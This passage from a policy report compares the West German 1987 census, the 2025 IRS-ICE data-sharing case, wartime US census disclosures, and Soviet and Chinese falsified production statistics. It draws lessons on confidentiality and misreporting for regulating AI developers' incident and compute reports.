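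| Measure | Result | What it may reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Polls on intended refusal | About 2% in one account; in another, a fall from 7% to 4% in three weeks | Plans, which people often don't carry out |
| Forms still missing at the end of 1987 | Under 2% nationally, but 3–9% in Hamburg, Bremen and West Berlin | Refusals, late returns and pending court cases |
| Forms returned by post instead of to a census taker | 33% nationally, from 6% around Lichtenfels, a small Bavarian town, to 63% around Bergisch Gladbach, near Cologne | Distrust of census takers, empty homes, or census takers who wanted less work |
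| Returns filled in from the population register | Far below 1% of those processed so far | Final refusals and long absences |

The figures for missing forms kept falling as cities fined people who still refused to return them. Frohman reports that by the spring of 1988 most cities put the boycott at less than 1%. The 4% poll figure comes from a 1987 government answer to the Deutscher Bundestag, the federal parliament. Even 4% is far below the 45% who rejected a general duty to fill in the form in 1983, but the questions were different, and by 1987 people who refused could be fined.

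The low refusal rate does not show that the answers were accurate. The federal government reported in February 1988 that the data were good, matched the quality of the 1970 census and showed no sign of widespread deliberate falsification. However, *Volkszählung und »innere Sicherheit«*, by the civil liberties group Humanistische Union (1988), cited reports that 40% to 60% of postal forms in the larger cities of Baden-Württemberg were wrong or incomplete.

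Both accounts could be correct. The critics' figure appears to describe forms as they arrived at local census offices, while the government judged the forms after those offices had corrected them. Many of the errors were trivial, such as a missing entry for a small child's marital status. But the soft boycott called for plausible lies, which are much harder for a clerk to notice than blanks.

The best way to find such lies would have been to check a sample of forms against second interviews with the same people. Statisticians had checked individual cases after earlier censuses, and the government's scientific advisers wanted to do so again, but data protection rules now prevented it. The separation meant to encourage truthful answers therefore also made false ones much harder to detect. The advisers complained of a fundamental contradiction between these limits and their task of improving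 census methods.

*Volkszählung 1987*, the federal statistical office's review of the census (Statistisches Bundesamt 1992), described other drawbacks. Residents of prisons and psychiatric hospitals had a right to be counted anonymously, and their count depended on how well the head of each institution cooperated. This led to an undercount, and some people who lived alone and were away in an institution may not have been counted anywhere. Staff found some errors only after they had destroyed the original forms, so they could not trace the cause. The authorities had budgeted 715.7 million marks for the census, and the municipalities' share was well above plan, partly because of the separation rules.

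The legal changes seem to have reassured some people more than others. Frohman finds that the moderate middle classes, who had supported the protest in 1983, largely stayed out of the 1987 boycott. Greens and other activists continued to oppose the census, many because they distrusted the state rather than because they objected to a particular clause. In an open letter published by the Humanistische Union, the political scientist Wolf-Dieter Narr wrote that many who complied had done so reluctantly, after long family arguments. Narr supported the boycott and gave no figures, but the official participation rate would not distinguish reluctant from willing compliance.

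The authorities also gave new reasons for distrust to people who had expected the state to use the census against its opponents. State police forces entered boycotters in a national database, on the theory that terrorists begin with small offences. The federal privacy commissioner found 21,000 names in the file, more than half of them listed for minor property damage such as cutting the code number off a census form. He concluded that about three-quarters of the names should not have been there without other evidence. According to Frohman, local offices also widely ignored the precautions the court had ordered, although the government said judges had nearly always found the offices' practice lawful.

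### The US tax agreement of April 2025

Section 6103 of the US tax code makes tax returns and related information confidential, with listed exceptions. Congress wrote the rule after the Watergate scandal exposed political abuse of tax records. One exception lets the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) help federal agencies investigate crimes unrelated to tax. CPA Practice Advisor's *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement* explains that the requesting agency must first give the IRS the person's name and address, so the agency can get records only on people it has already identified.

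On 7 April 2025 the IRS and the Department of Homeland Security signed a memorandum on how Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) could use this exception to obtain "addresses of persons subject to criminal investigation". The IRS promised to check that each request was complete and valid. According to Parker Tax Publishing, the IRS manual had treated requests for only an address as non-compliant with the statute, which Congress had not changed. The acting IRS commissioner resigned over the deal, and Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Violated Privacy Law in ICE Data Sharing, Judge Confirms* (2026) reports that several other officials also quit.

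That summer ICE asked for the addresses of 1.28 million people. The IRS ran the list through a computer script and in August sent back 47,289 addresses, about 3.7% of those requested. The risk to people who had filed returns was probably higher than 3.7%, because the IRS would have had no current address for many of those who had never filed. For example, if a fifth of the people on the list had filed, the IRS would have disclosed the addresses of about 18% of those filers.

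FedScoop's *IRS broke the law more than 40K times by sharing addresses* reports that the script properly matched only 4,594 people by address. For the other 42,695, it relied on a taxpayer identification number and checked only that the address field contained something resembling a zip code. According to Thomson Reuters, a federal judge observed that ICE could have entered "Don't Care 12345" as the address and still received the real one.

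### The court rulings to December 2026

Immigrant groups, taxpayer advocates and unions challenged the arrangement in three cases. The rulings can look contradictory because some judges considered the memorandum's terms and others considered what the IRS did.

| Date | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Federal trial court, Washington, DC | The memorandum does not violate the tax code |
| November 2025 | A different judge of the same court | The IRS must stop the transfers, which are probably unlawful |
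| February 2026 | Federal trial court, Massachusetts | ICE may not use the data it has received |
| 24 February 2026 | D.C. Circuit (appeals court) | The May 2025 ruling stands, because the IRS may disclose addresses on a valid request |
| 26 February 2026 | The judge who had ruled in November | The IRS broke the law about 42,695 times |
| 8 September 2026 | D.C. Circuit | The November 2025 order stands |

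In February, the D.C. Circuit (2026) read the exception as covering requests for an address alone, so the IRS manual had been stricter than the statute. FedScoop's *Appeals court gives OK to IRS to keep sharing information with ICE* reports that the court treated the memorandum as a policy statement with no legal force. The court did not rule on how the IRS had handled the 1.28 million requests. By then, the IRS had admitted in another case that it might have supplied addresses in response to incomplete requests.

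The September ruling addressed those requests. Mundo Now's *Federal Appeals Court Blocks IRS Data Sharing With ICE* (2026) reports that the IRS had processed entries such as "unknown address", that ICE had named the same contact person for all 1.28 million people, and that ICE had not adequately explained why each person's record mattered to an investigation. The last two defects could affect even the 4,594 requests with a matching address. When the government complained that the order hindered law enforcement, the court replied "that's a gripe with Congress, not the court", according to The Straits Times' *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities*.

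The ruling leaves the exception in place, so the IRS may still supply a newer address if ICE sends a complete request about a named person under criminal investigation. The order mainly prevents bulk transfers, because an agency would find it very hard to prepare a proper request for each of a million people.

The Massachusetts order is the only one that limits what ICE may do with the addresses it already has. The government has appealed, and Shaw reports that the appeal was still pending in August 2026. Such an order is difficult to supervise, and a court can block further transfers much more effectively than it can stop officials from using data they already have. If an agent visits a house whose address is in both the IRS file and a state driving record, the person inside can't easily tell which one led the agent there.

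### Whether immigrants stopped filing

The plaintiffs and their supporters argue that people will pay tax voluntarily only if the government keeps their returns confidential. In a 2026 brief, 115 Members of Congress argue that Congress wrote section 6103 partly to encourage every taxpayer to comply. FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* reports that Nina Olson, who heads one of the groups that sued, said trust in the tax system depends on protecting taxpayers' information. These are reasons to expect fewer returns, but they don't show that filing has fallen.

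It is not yet clear how many immigrants have stopped filing because of the agreement. The two departments signed it eight days before the usual filing deadline of 15 April 2025, so returns for that year are of little use in measuring its effect. The spring of 2026 was the first full filing season after the transfer. Researchers could count returns filed with individual taxpayer identification numbers, which the IRS issues to people who can't get a social security number. But that count would also fall if immigrants left the country, lost their jobs or were deported. The September ruling also did not establish that the 47,289 records belonged to people who used such numbers.

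A forecast of lost revenue needs further assumptions. An employee who stops filing may still pay tax, because employers withhold it from wages, and may lose a refund. The government loses more if the same person moves to a job that pays cash. A useful forecast would therefore have to estimate the drop in filing and the move to cash jobs separately, and neither estimate would measure what immigrants have done.

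### The US census during the Second World War

The West German protesters' fears had an American precedent. When people answered the 1940 US census, the law kept individual answers confidential. The wartime suspension of census confidentiality, from March 1942 to 1947, applied to these answers as well as to companies' returns. Because people had already answered, they could not protect themselves by refusing. The Los Angeles Times (2007) reports that the Census Bureau had helped lobby for the suspension.

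During World War II, the US Census Bureau gave officials block-by-block figures showing where Japanese Americans lived in seven western and southern states, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II*. The army used census figures when it removed Japanese Americans from the West Coast to inland camps. In August 1943 the Secret Service, investigating a reported threat to President Roosevelt, asked for a list of all Japanese Americans in Washington, DC. The Bureau provided information on 79 people within seven days. HeraldNet quotes William Seltzer, one of the two researchers who found the records, as saying that this speed suggested "a well-established path". The records show named individuals only in Washington, so how often the Bureau disclosed names remains unknown.

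According to Fordham University's summary, the researchers concluded that the Bureau had broken no law, because the 1942 Act permitted the disclosures. The people affected, most of whom could not have known about the disclosures, would have had little ground for a lawsuit even if they had. The Bureau apologised in 2000 for sharing the group figures. The first confirmation that it had also shared data on individuals came only in 2007, according to History News Network's *In 1943, Census released Japanese Americans' individual data*.

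The block figures are the more troubling disclosure for anyone designing a statistical pledge, because they named nobody. A promise to publish only totals keeps individuals from being singled out, but the army was acting against everyone of Japanese ancestry and did not need names to decide which streets to search. The 2002 statistical confidentiality act defines forbidden uses by their effect on a particular respondent, so it might not have stopped the Bureau from producing such figures. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so an industry total could similarly justify action against all of them.

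### How long each promise lasted

| | West German census | US tax data | US wartime census |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of protection | Constitutional right | Statute with listed exceptions | Statute with no constitutional backing |
| How officials could get around it | Change the constitution, persuade the court or ignore the rules | Stretch an exception, or ask Congress for a wider one | Ask Congress to suspend it |
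| When a court stepped in | Before the census began | After the IRS had sent 47,289 addresses | Never |
| What became of the promise | The court still applied the right in 2018 | The statute survives, and the courts have blocked the bulk procedure | Congress suspended it for five years |

The constitutional ruling has been the most durable. In 2018 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the rules for the 2011 census after testing them against the right it had recognised in 1983. The German parliament can't remove that right by an ordinary vote. But the right did not stop the police from recording the names of census protesters in their files, and enforcing it depended on privacy commissioners who inspected those files.

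Section 6103 has lasted almost 50 years, but its exceptions made its promise of confidentiality less certain than taxpayers may have assumed. The agreement relied on a new reading of existing law, and the IRS carried it out with a carelessly written computer script. Judges could stop the transfers because the statute specified what each request had to contain. If it had let the IRS share addresses whenever this was "appropriate", the plaintiffs would have had a much weaker case. SB 53 uses that word to describe the state agencies that may receive incident reports.

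A use restriction for AI incident reports, such as the one in Moran's bill, would have the same weakness as the American census promise. Congress can't bind its successors, so a later Congress could repeal the restriction after a disaster and open reports that developers had filed years before.

Deleting the data is the surest protection against a change in the law. No later parliament could have used the names on the 1987 West German forms once the statistical offices had destroyed them. An AI safety office could delete developers' names from old incident reports after the developers had fixed the faults. It could then no longer tell that the same company had reported the same fault three times in five years, much as the German statisticians could no longer trace their own errors.

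## Production returns used to judge managers and officials in the Soviet Union and China

Soviet planners collected factory managers' output reports largely to decide whom to reward and whom to punish, so they never promised to keep the reports out of those decisions. China's Communist Party has promoted local officials partly on the growth they report, although Chinese law protects the individual business returns behind the figures. In both countries, the people being judged could influence the numbers, and many inflated them. An AI developer reporting on compute or incidents would be more tempted to omit information than to inflate it.

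### False output reports in Soviet factories and farms

Soviet planners gave ministries and regions production quotas, which ministries and local authorities divided among factories and farms. A director whose monthly output fell one percentage point short of the quota lost a bonus usually worth 20% to 50% of basic salary. Repeated failure could damage a career. Other managers shared the gains from success, so they had reason to support a false report. Lying about the plan was a crime because the plan had legal force. Goods that were reported but never produced were called *pripiski* in Russian.

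In *Forging Success*, Harrison (2010) studied this fraud using two sets of once-secret records. One contains summaries of 59 of the 160 trials that followed a secret decree of July 1946. The other covers 1943 to 1962 and contains 101 complaints examined by Communist Party investigators, who considered 88 of them proven. Where the files give a figure, the false part of the report averaged 25% of the plan in the trials and 22% in the party cases. Harrison sorted the party cases by method of fraud, though 31 had too little detail to classify and some involved more than one method.

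| Method | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden reserves | A cotton farm used undeclared land to overstate its yields | 5 |
| Borrowing from the next period | A factory counted tanks it had not finished | 21 |
| Simple fraud | Builders handed over apartment blocks without plumbing or, in some cases, roofs | 15 |
| Joint schemes | Farms sold the state potatoes they did not have, then bought them back on paper | 23 |

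The tank factory, in the Urals city of Cheliabinsk, reported on 31 August 1943 that it had met its August quota. It finished the August tanks on 15 September, so it ended September with 44% of that month's quota still to build. The provincial party secretary knew this and told the director to catch up quietly by 5 October. On 2 October the factory reported that it had built 100.3% of its September quota, which it did not meet until mid-October. Meanwhile it won third prize in a national contest between factories. Its workers knew that the prize was undeserved and began to grumble, which probably exposed the fraud.

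Most false reports needed help from outside the factory, because a buyer would notice if the goods did not arrive. In 1960, local officials in Ovruch, in western Ukraine, arranged for farms to sell the state 2,000 tons of potatoes and "store" them until spring. The state paid the farms 680,000 rubles. In spring the farms had no potatoes to deliver, so they bought them back at the retail price for 1.4 million rubles. The farms met their sales plan and the state buyer could show a profit, but the farms lost 720,000 rubles and the industrial towns of eastern Ukraine went without the potatoes.

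The average party case involved five people, and the largest involved 76. About a fifth of those implicated worked for local party or government bodies, which needed good results from the factories and farms below them to impress their own superiors. Another 8% were buyers.

### What limited the fraud

Fear of exposure kept some managers from lying on a large scale. Former Soviet officials who had emigrated told interviewers that small falsifications were common but large ones were dangerous. Insiders could report a manager to Moscow, though the authorities did little to protect informants from retaliation. Large falsifications also involved more people who might talk.

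Managers had a reason not to exaggerate much even if nobody checked, because planners tended to raise the next quota after a good result. In 16 party cases that record the false claim, the median claim was 100.9% of the plan.

Punishment did less to limit false reporting. After the 1946 decree, courts convicted 242 of the first 249 people prosecuted and sentenced four to death. In June 1947 the Russian republic's justice minister asked to stop reporting on the campaign, because there were few new cases and none concerned an offence committed after the decree. The threat may have worked, or prosecutors may have lost interest, but party investigators recorded another peak in cases in the early 1950s and a much higher one in 1960. Four-fifths of party cases ended in a transfer to another job or something milder, partly because experienced managers were hard to replace.

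The 1960 peak ended in a scandal in Riazan, a rural province near Moscow. Its party chief, Aleksei Larionov, had promised an enormous increase in meat deliveries, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, publicly endorsed the promise. Riazan slaughtered breeding stock, bought meat from neighbouring provinces and counted some deliveries more than once. When the fraud became public, Larionov shot himself. Harrison points out that complying more honestly would have been worse in the long run, because Larionov would have had to slaughter even more animals.

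These records can't show how common false reporting was, because they contain only frauds that somebody detected and officials chose to pursue. The Russian republic summarised only about a quarter of its trials, perhaps the most serious ones. Nobody knows how many complaints the party investigators turned away. The averages of 22% and 25% therefore come from fairly spectacular frauds and probably far exceed the typical exaggeration.

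The same problem affects the peaks, since a rise in cases could mean more fraud or more investigation. Harrison argues that fraud increased. Investigators who search harder should find more small cases, but the average fraud was larger in the years with more cases. In 1961 party investigators also admitted that they had neglected warnings about false farm reports.

Fraud distorts measured growth only if the rate of exaggeration changes. The economist Alec Nove had suggested that Soviet managers probably cheated about equally every year, which would inflate the reported level of output but not its growth. If a factory overstates its output by 10% two years in a row, its reported growth rate is correct. If the exaggeration rises from 10% to 12%, true growth of 5% appears as 6.9%. Harrison concludes that fraud probably did not bias measured long-run Soviet growth much but may have distorted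 the figures for individual years.

### How much China's growth was overstated

During China's Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's drive for rapid industrialisation, regional leaders exaggerated grain harvests. The economist Wei Xiong notes that this may have led the state to take too much grain from the countryside, and he cites research attributing the severity of the 1959–61 famine to excessive procurement.

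Modern Chinese officials compete on broader measures. In 1998 the Communist Party's personnel department told assessors to consider economic development when evaluating local officials. Local statistical offices formally belong to the National Bureau of Statistics, but local governments have funded them and promoted their staff. From 2003, the output reported by the provinces added up to more than the bureau's national figure, and the excess settled at about 5%. The bureau corrected the national total but did not publish corrected figures for each province, perhaps to avoid confronting powerful local leaders.

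Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts*, tested whether the bureau had corrected enough by comparing reported output with revenue from value-added tax, which firms pay on the value they add to their goods. Local governments had much less reason to inflate tax receipts, because they had to hand most of the money to Beijing. If the rules and the level of evasion stay the same, tax revenue should grow about as fast as output. But between 2009 and 2016, tax revenue from industry grew 3.4 percentage points a year more slowly than reported industrial output.

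Chen and colleagues used such gaps to correct the figures for industry, construction and trade, and kept the official figures for other services. They estimated that the economy grew 9.65% a year in 2010–16, before adjusting for inflation, compared with the official 11.5%. Over seven years, the lower rate would leave the economy about 11% smaller than the official rate would.

They also estimated output from electricity use, rail freight, foreign trade and other indicators that local officials were less likely to manipulate, based on how these indicators were related to output before 2008. In a comment published with the paper, the economist David Dollar compared the tax method with a version of this indicator method that left out tax revenue and satellite images of night lights.

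| Period | Overstatement by the tax method | Overstatement by the statistical model |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–11 | 3.3 points a year | −0.4 points (growth understated) |
| 2012–16 | 1.3 points a year | 1.0 point a year |
| 2010–16 | 1.8 points a year | 0.6 points a year |

Dollar suspects that tax changes explain the disagreement over 2010–11. China had restored tax exemptions for some exporters during the financial crisis, so exports could recover without raising tax revenue. He sees good evidence for an overstatement of about one point a year. That seems the safest estimate, since both methods give a similar figure when the crisis years are excluded.

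Xiong pointed out that Liaoning, Tianjin and Inner Mongolia have admitted to inflating tax revenue as well as output, so the tax method would understate the problem if that inflation grew over time. But the admissions usually came from new leaders whose predecessors had been brought down by corruption charges, and a province that looked poorer could ask Beijing for more money. He also noted a suggestion that fast-growing provinces may under-report output to reduce what they owe the central government. Another economist, Eswar Prasad, thought official figures might miss some of the growth in services, which are harder to tax.

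### Direct reporting and the Statistics Law

Since 2012, firms in China's main industrial survey have entered their figures directly into an online database that the national bureau controls. The aim was to stop local statistical officers from altering returns on their way to Beijing. A local official can still tell a firm what to enter, and Chen and colleagues cite a case of manipulation that the bureau knows well. Both estimates for 2012–16 also suggest that the bureau was still overstating growth, but they are an imperfect test of direct reporting because national output figures draw on many other sources.

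In April 2024, the bureau's head, Kang, told legislators that some localities and departments still falsified data and that penalties were too low. The statement, *关于《中华人民共和国统计法（修正草案）》的说明* (Kang, 2024), explained a proposed amendment to the Statistics Law. The party had already made statistical manipulation a breach of its own discipline in December 2023, according to *Statistical manipulation gets stricter supervision* (Yang, 2024).

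Legislators passed the amendment in September 2024. The National People's Congress' *Statistics Law of the People's Republic of China (Amended in 2024)* (2024) forbids officials even to hint that a firm should file false data. The national bureau now also runs the calculation of regional output. The maximum fine for a firm that files false data rose from 200,000 to 500,000 yuan, according to the Huarong government's comparison of the old and new texts, *《中华人民共和国统计法》修改前后对照表*. A firm can be fined even if it inflated its return because an official told it to, though the official faces disciplinary action.

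The amendment has not ended the problem. In April 2026, China Information News (2026) reported that the bureau's inspectors had found weak supervision against data fraud at the Ministry of Civil Affairs. Revised rules for the agricultural census, in force since May 2026, add remote sensing and spot checks after the count, which depend less on the respondent, according to CGTN (2026).

The Statistics Law also forbids anyone to disclose survey data that could identify a respondent, or to use such data for anything except statistics. The amendment renumbered this restriction from Article 25 to Article 28 but did not change it. The National Bureau of Statistics' *Regulations for the Implementation of the Statistics Law* (2020) extend the protection to totals from which a reader could work out who a respondent is.

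The regulations forbid officials to use identifiable data "directly" as the basis for a licence decision or penalty, except to enforce the statistics laws. The word "directly" seems to allow indirect use. If a steel mill's survey return shows unusually high coal consumption, an environmental inspector might visit because of the return and fine the mill for what he finds. He could argue that the fine is based directly on his inspection. But the mill has the better argument, because the statute bans any non-statistical use, and choosing whom to inspect is hard to describe as statistics.

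This restriction would not remove the pressure that distorted China's growth figures, even if officials always obeyed it. The restriction protects a firm from penalties based on its own return, but superiors judged officials on regional totals, which the government publishes. A county leader seeking promotion would still want the steel mill to report more output.

### What carries over to AI developers

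An inflated output report eventually leaves somebody without tanks, potatoes or meat, but an unreported AI incident may have no victim outside the company. Regulators should therefore expect to discover a smaller share of unreported incidents than the share of missing deliveries that Soviet buyers discovered, though we can't tell from the Soviet records how much smaller.

The nearest Soviet equivalent to hiding computing power was using hidden reserves, such as the cotton farm's undeclared land. Harrison found only five such cases and suggests there were so few because the method usually worked. All five came to light because the manager was also breaking other rules and an insider complained. Five cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that protecting employees who report a developer may do more to expose hidden computing power than checking the developer's own paperwork.

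Cloud providers could check developers' reports, as buyers did for producers' reports in the Soviet Union, though they may not want to contradict a large customer. A developer that owns its chips has no cloud provider to check its report. The Chinese tax comparison suggests also checking the report against a figure that the developer has no reason to understate. For example, a company that reports little computing power to a regulator may have told investors that it spent heavily on chips.

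A Soviet manager with an impossible quota could not both report honestly and meet the plan. AI developers do not have to reach any particular number of incidents, so they can comply by telling the truth. A legislature could still recreate part of the manager's problem by demanding a root-cause analysis before engineers have had time to find the cause, because some developers would then submit a plausible guess.

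Private firms can also create the Soviet incentive to misreport by tying pay to results. Harrison cites a 2009 PricewaterhouseCoopers survey in which 6.6% of companies that did not tie senior executives' pay to performance had experienced accounting fraud, compared with 15.5% of those where performance determined more than half of that pay. The companies may have differed in other ways, but bonuses for having few safety incidents could distort an AI developer's internal records, much as injury targets seem to have distorted some American employers' injury logs.

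Soviet party officials covered for factories because they needed the factories' results to look good. If legislators judged the AI safety office that collects incident reports by whether reported incidents fell each year, its staff would have a similar reason to classify doubtful cases as not reportable.
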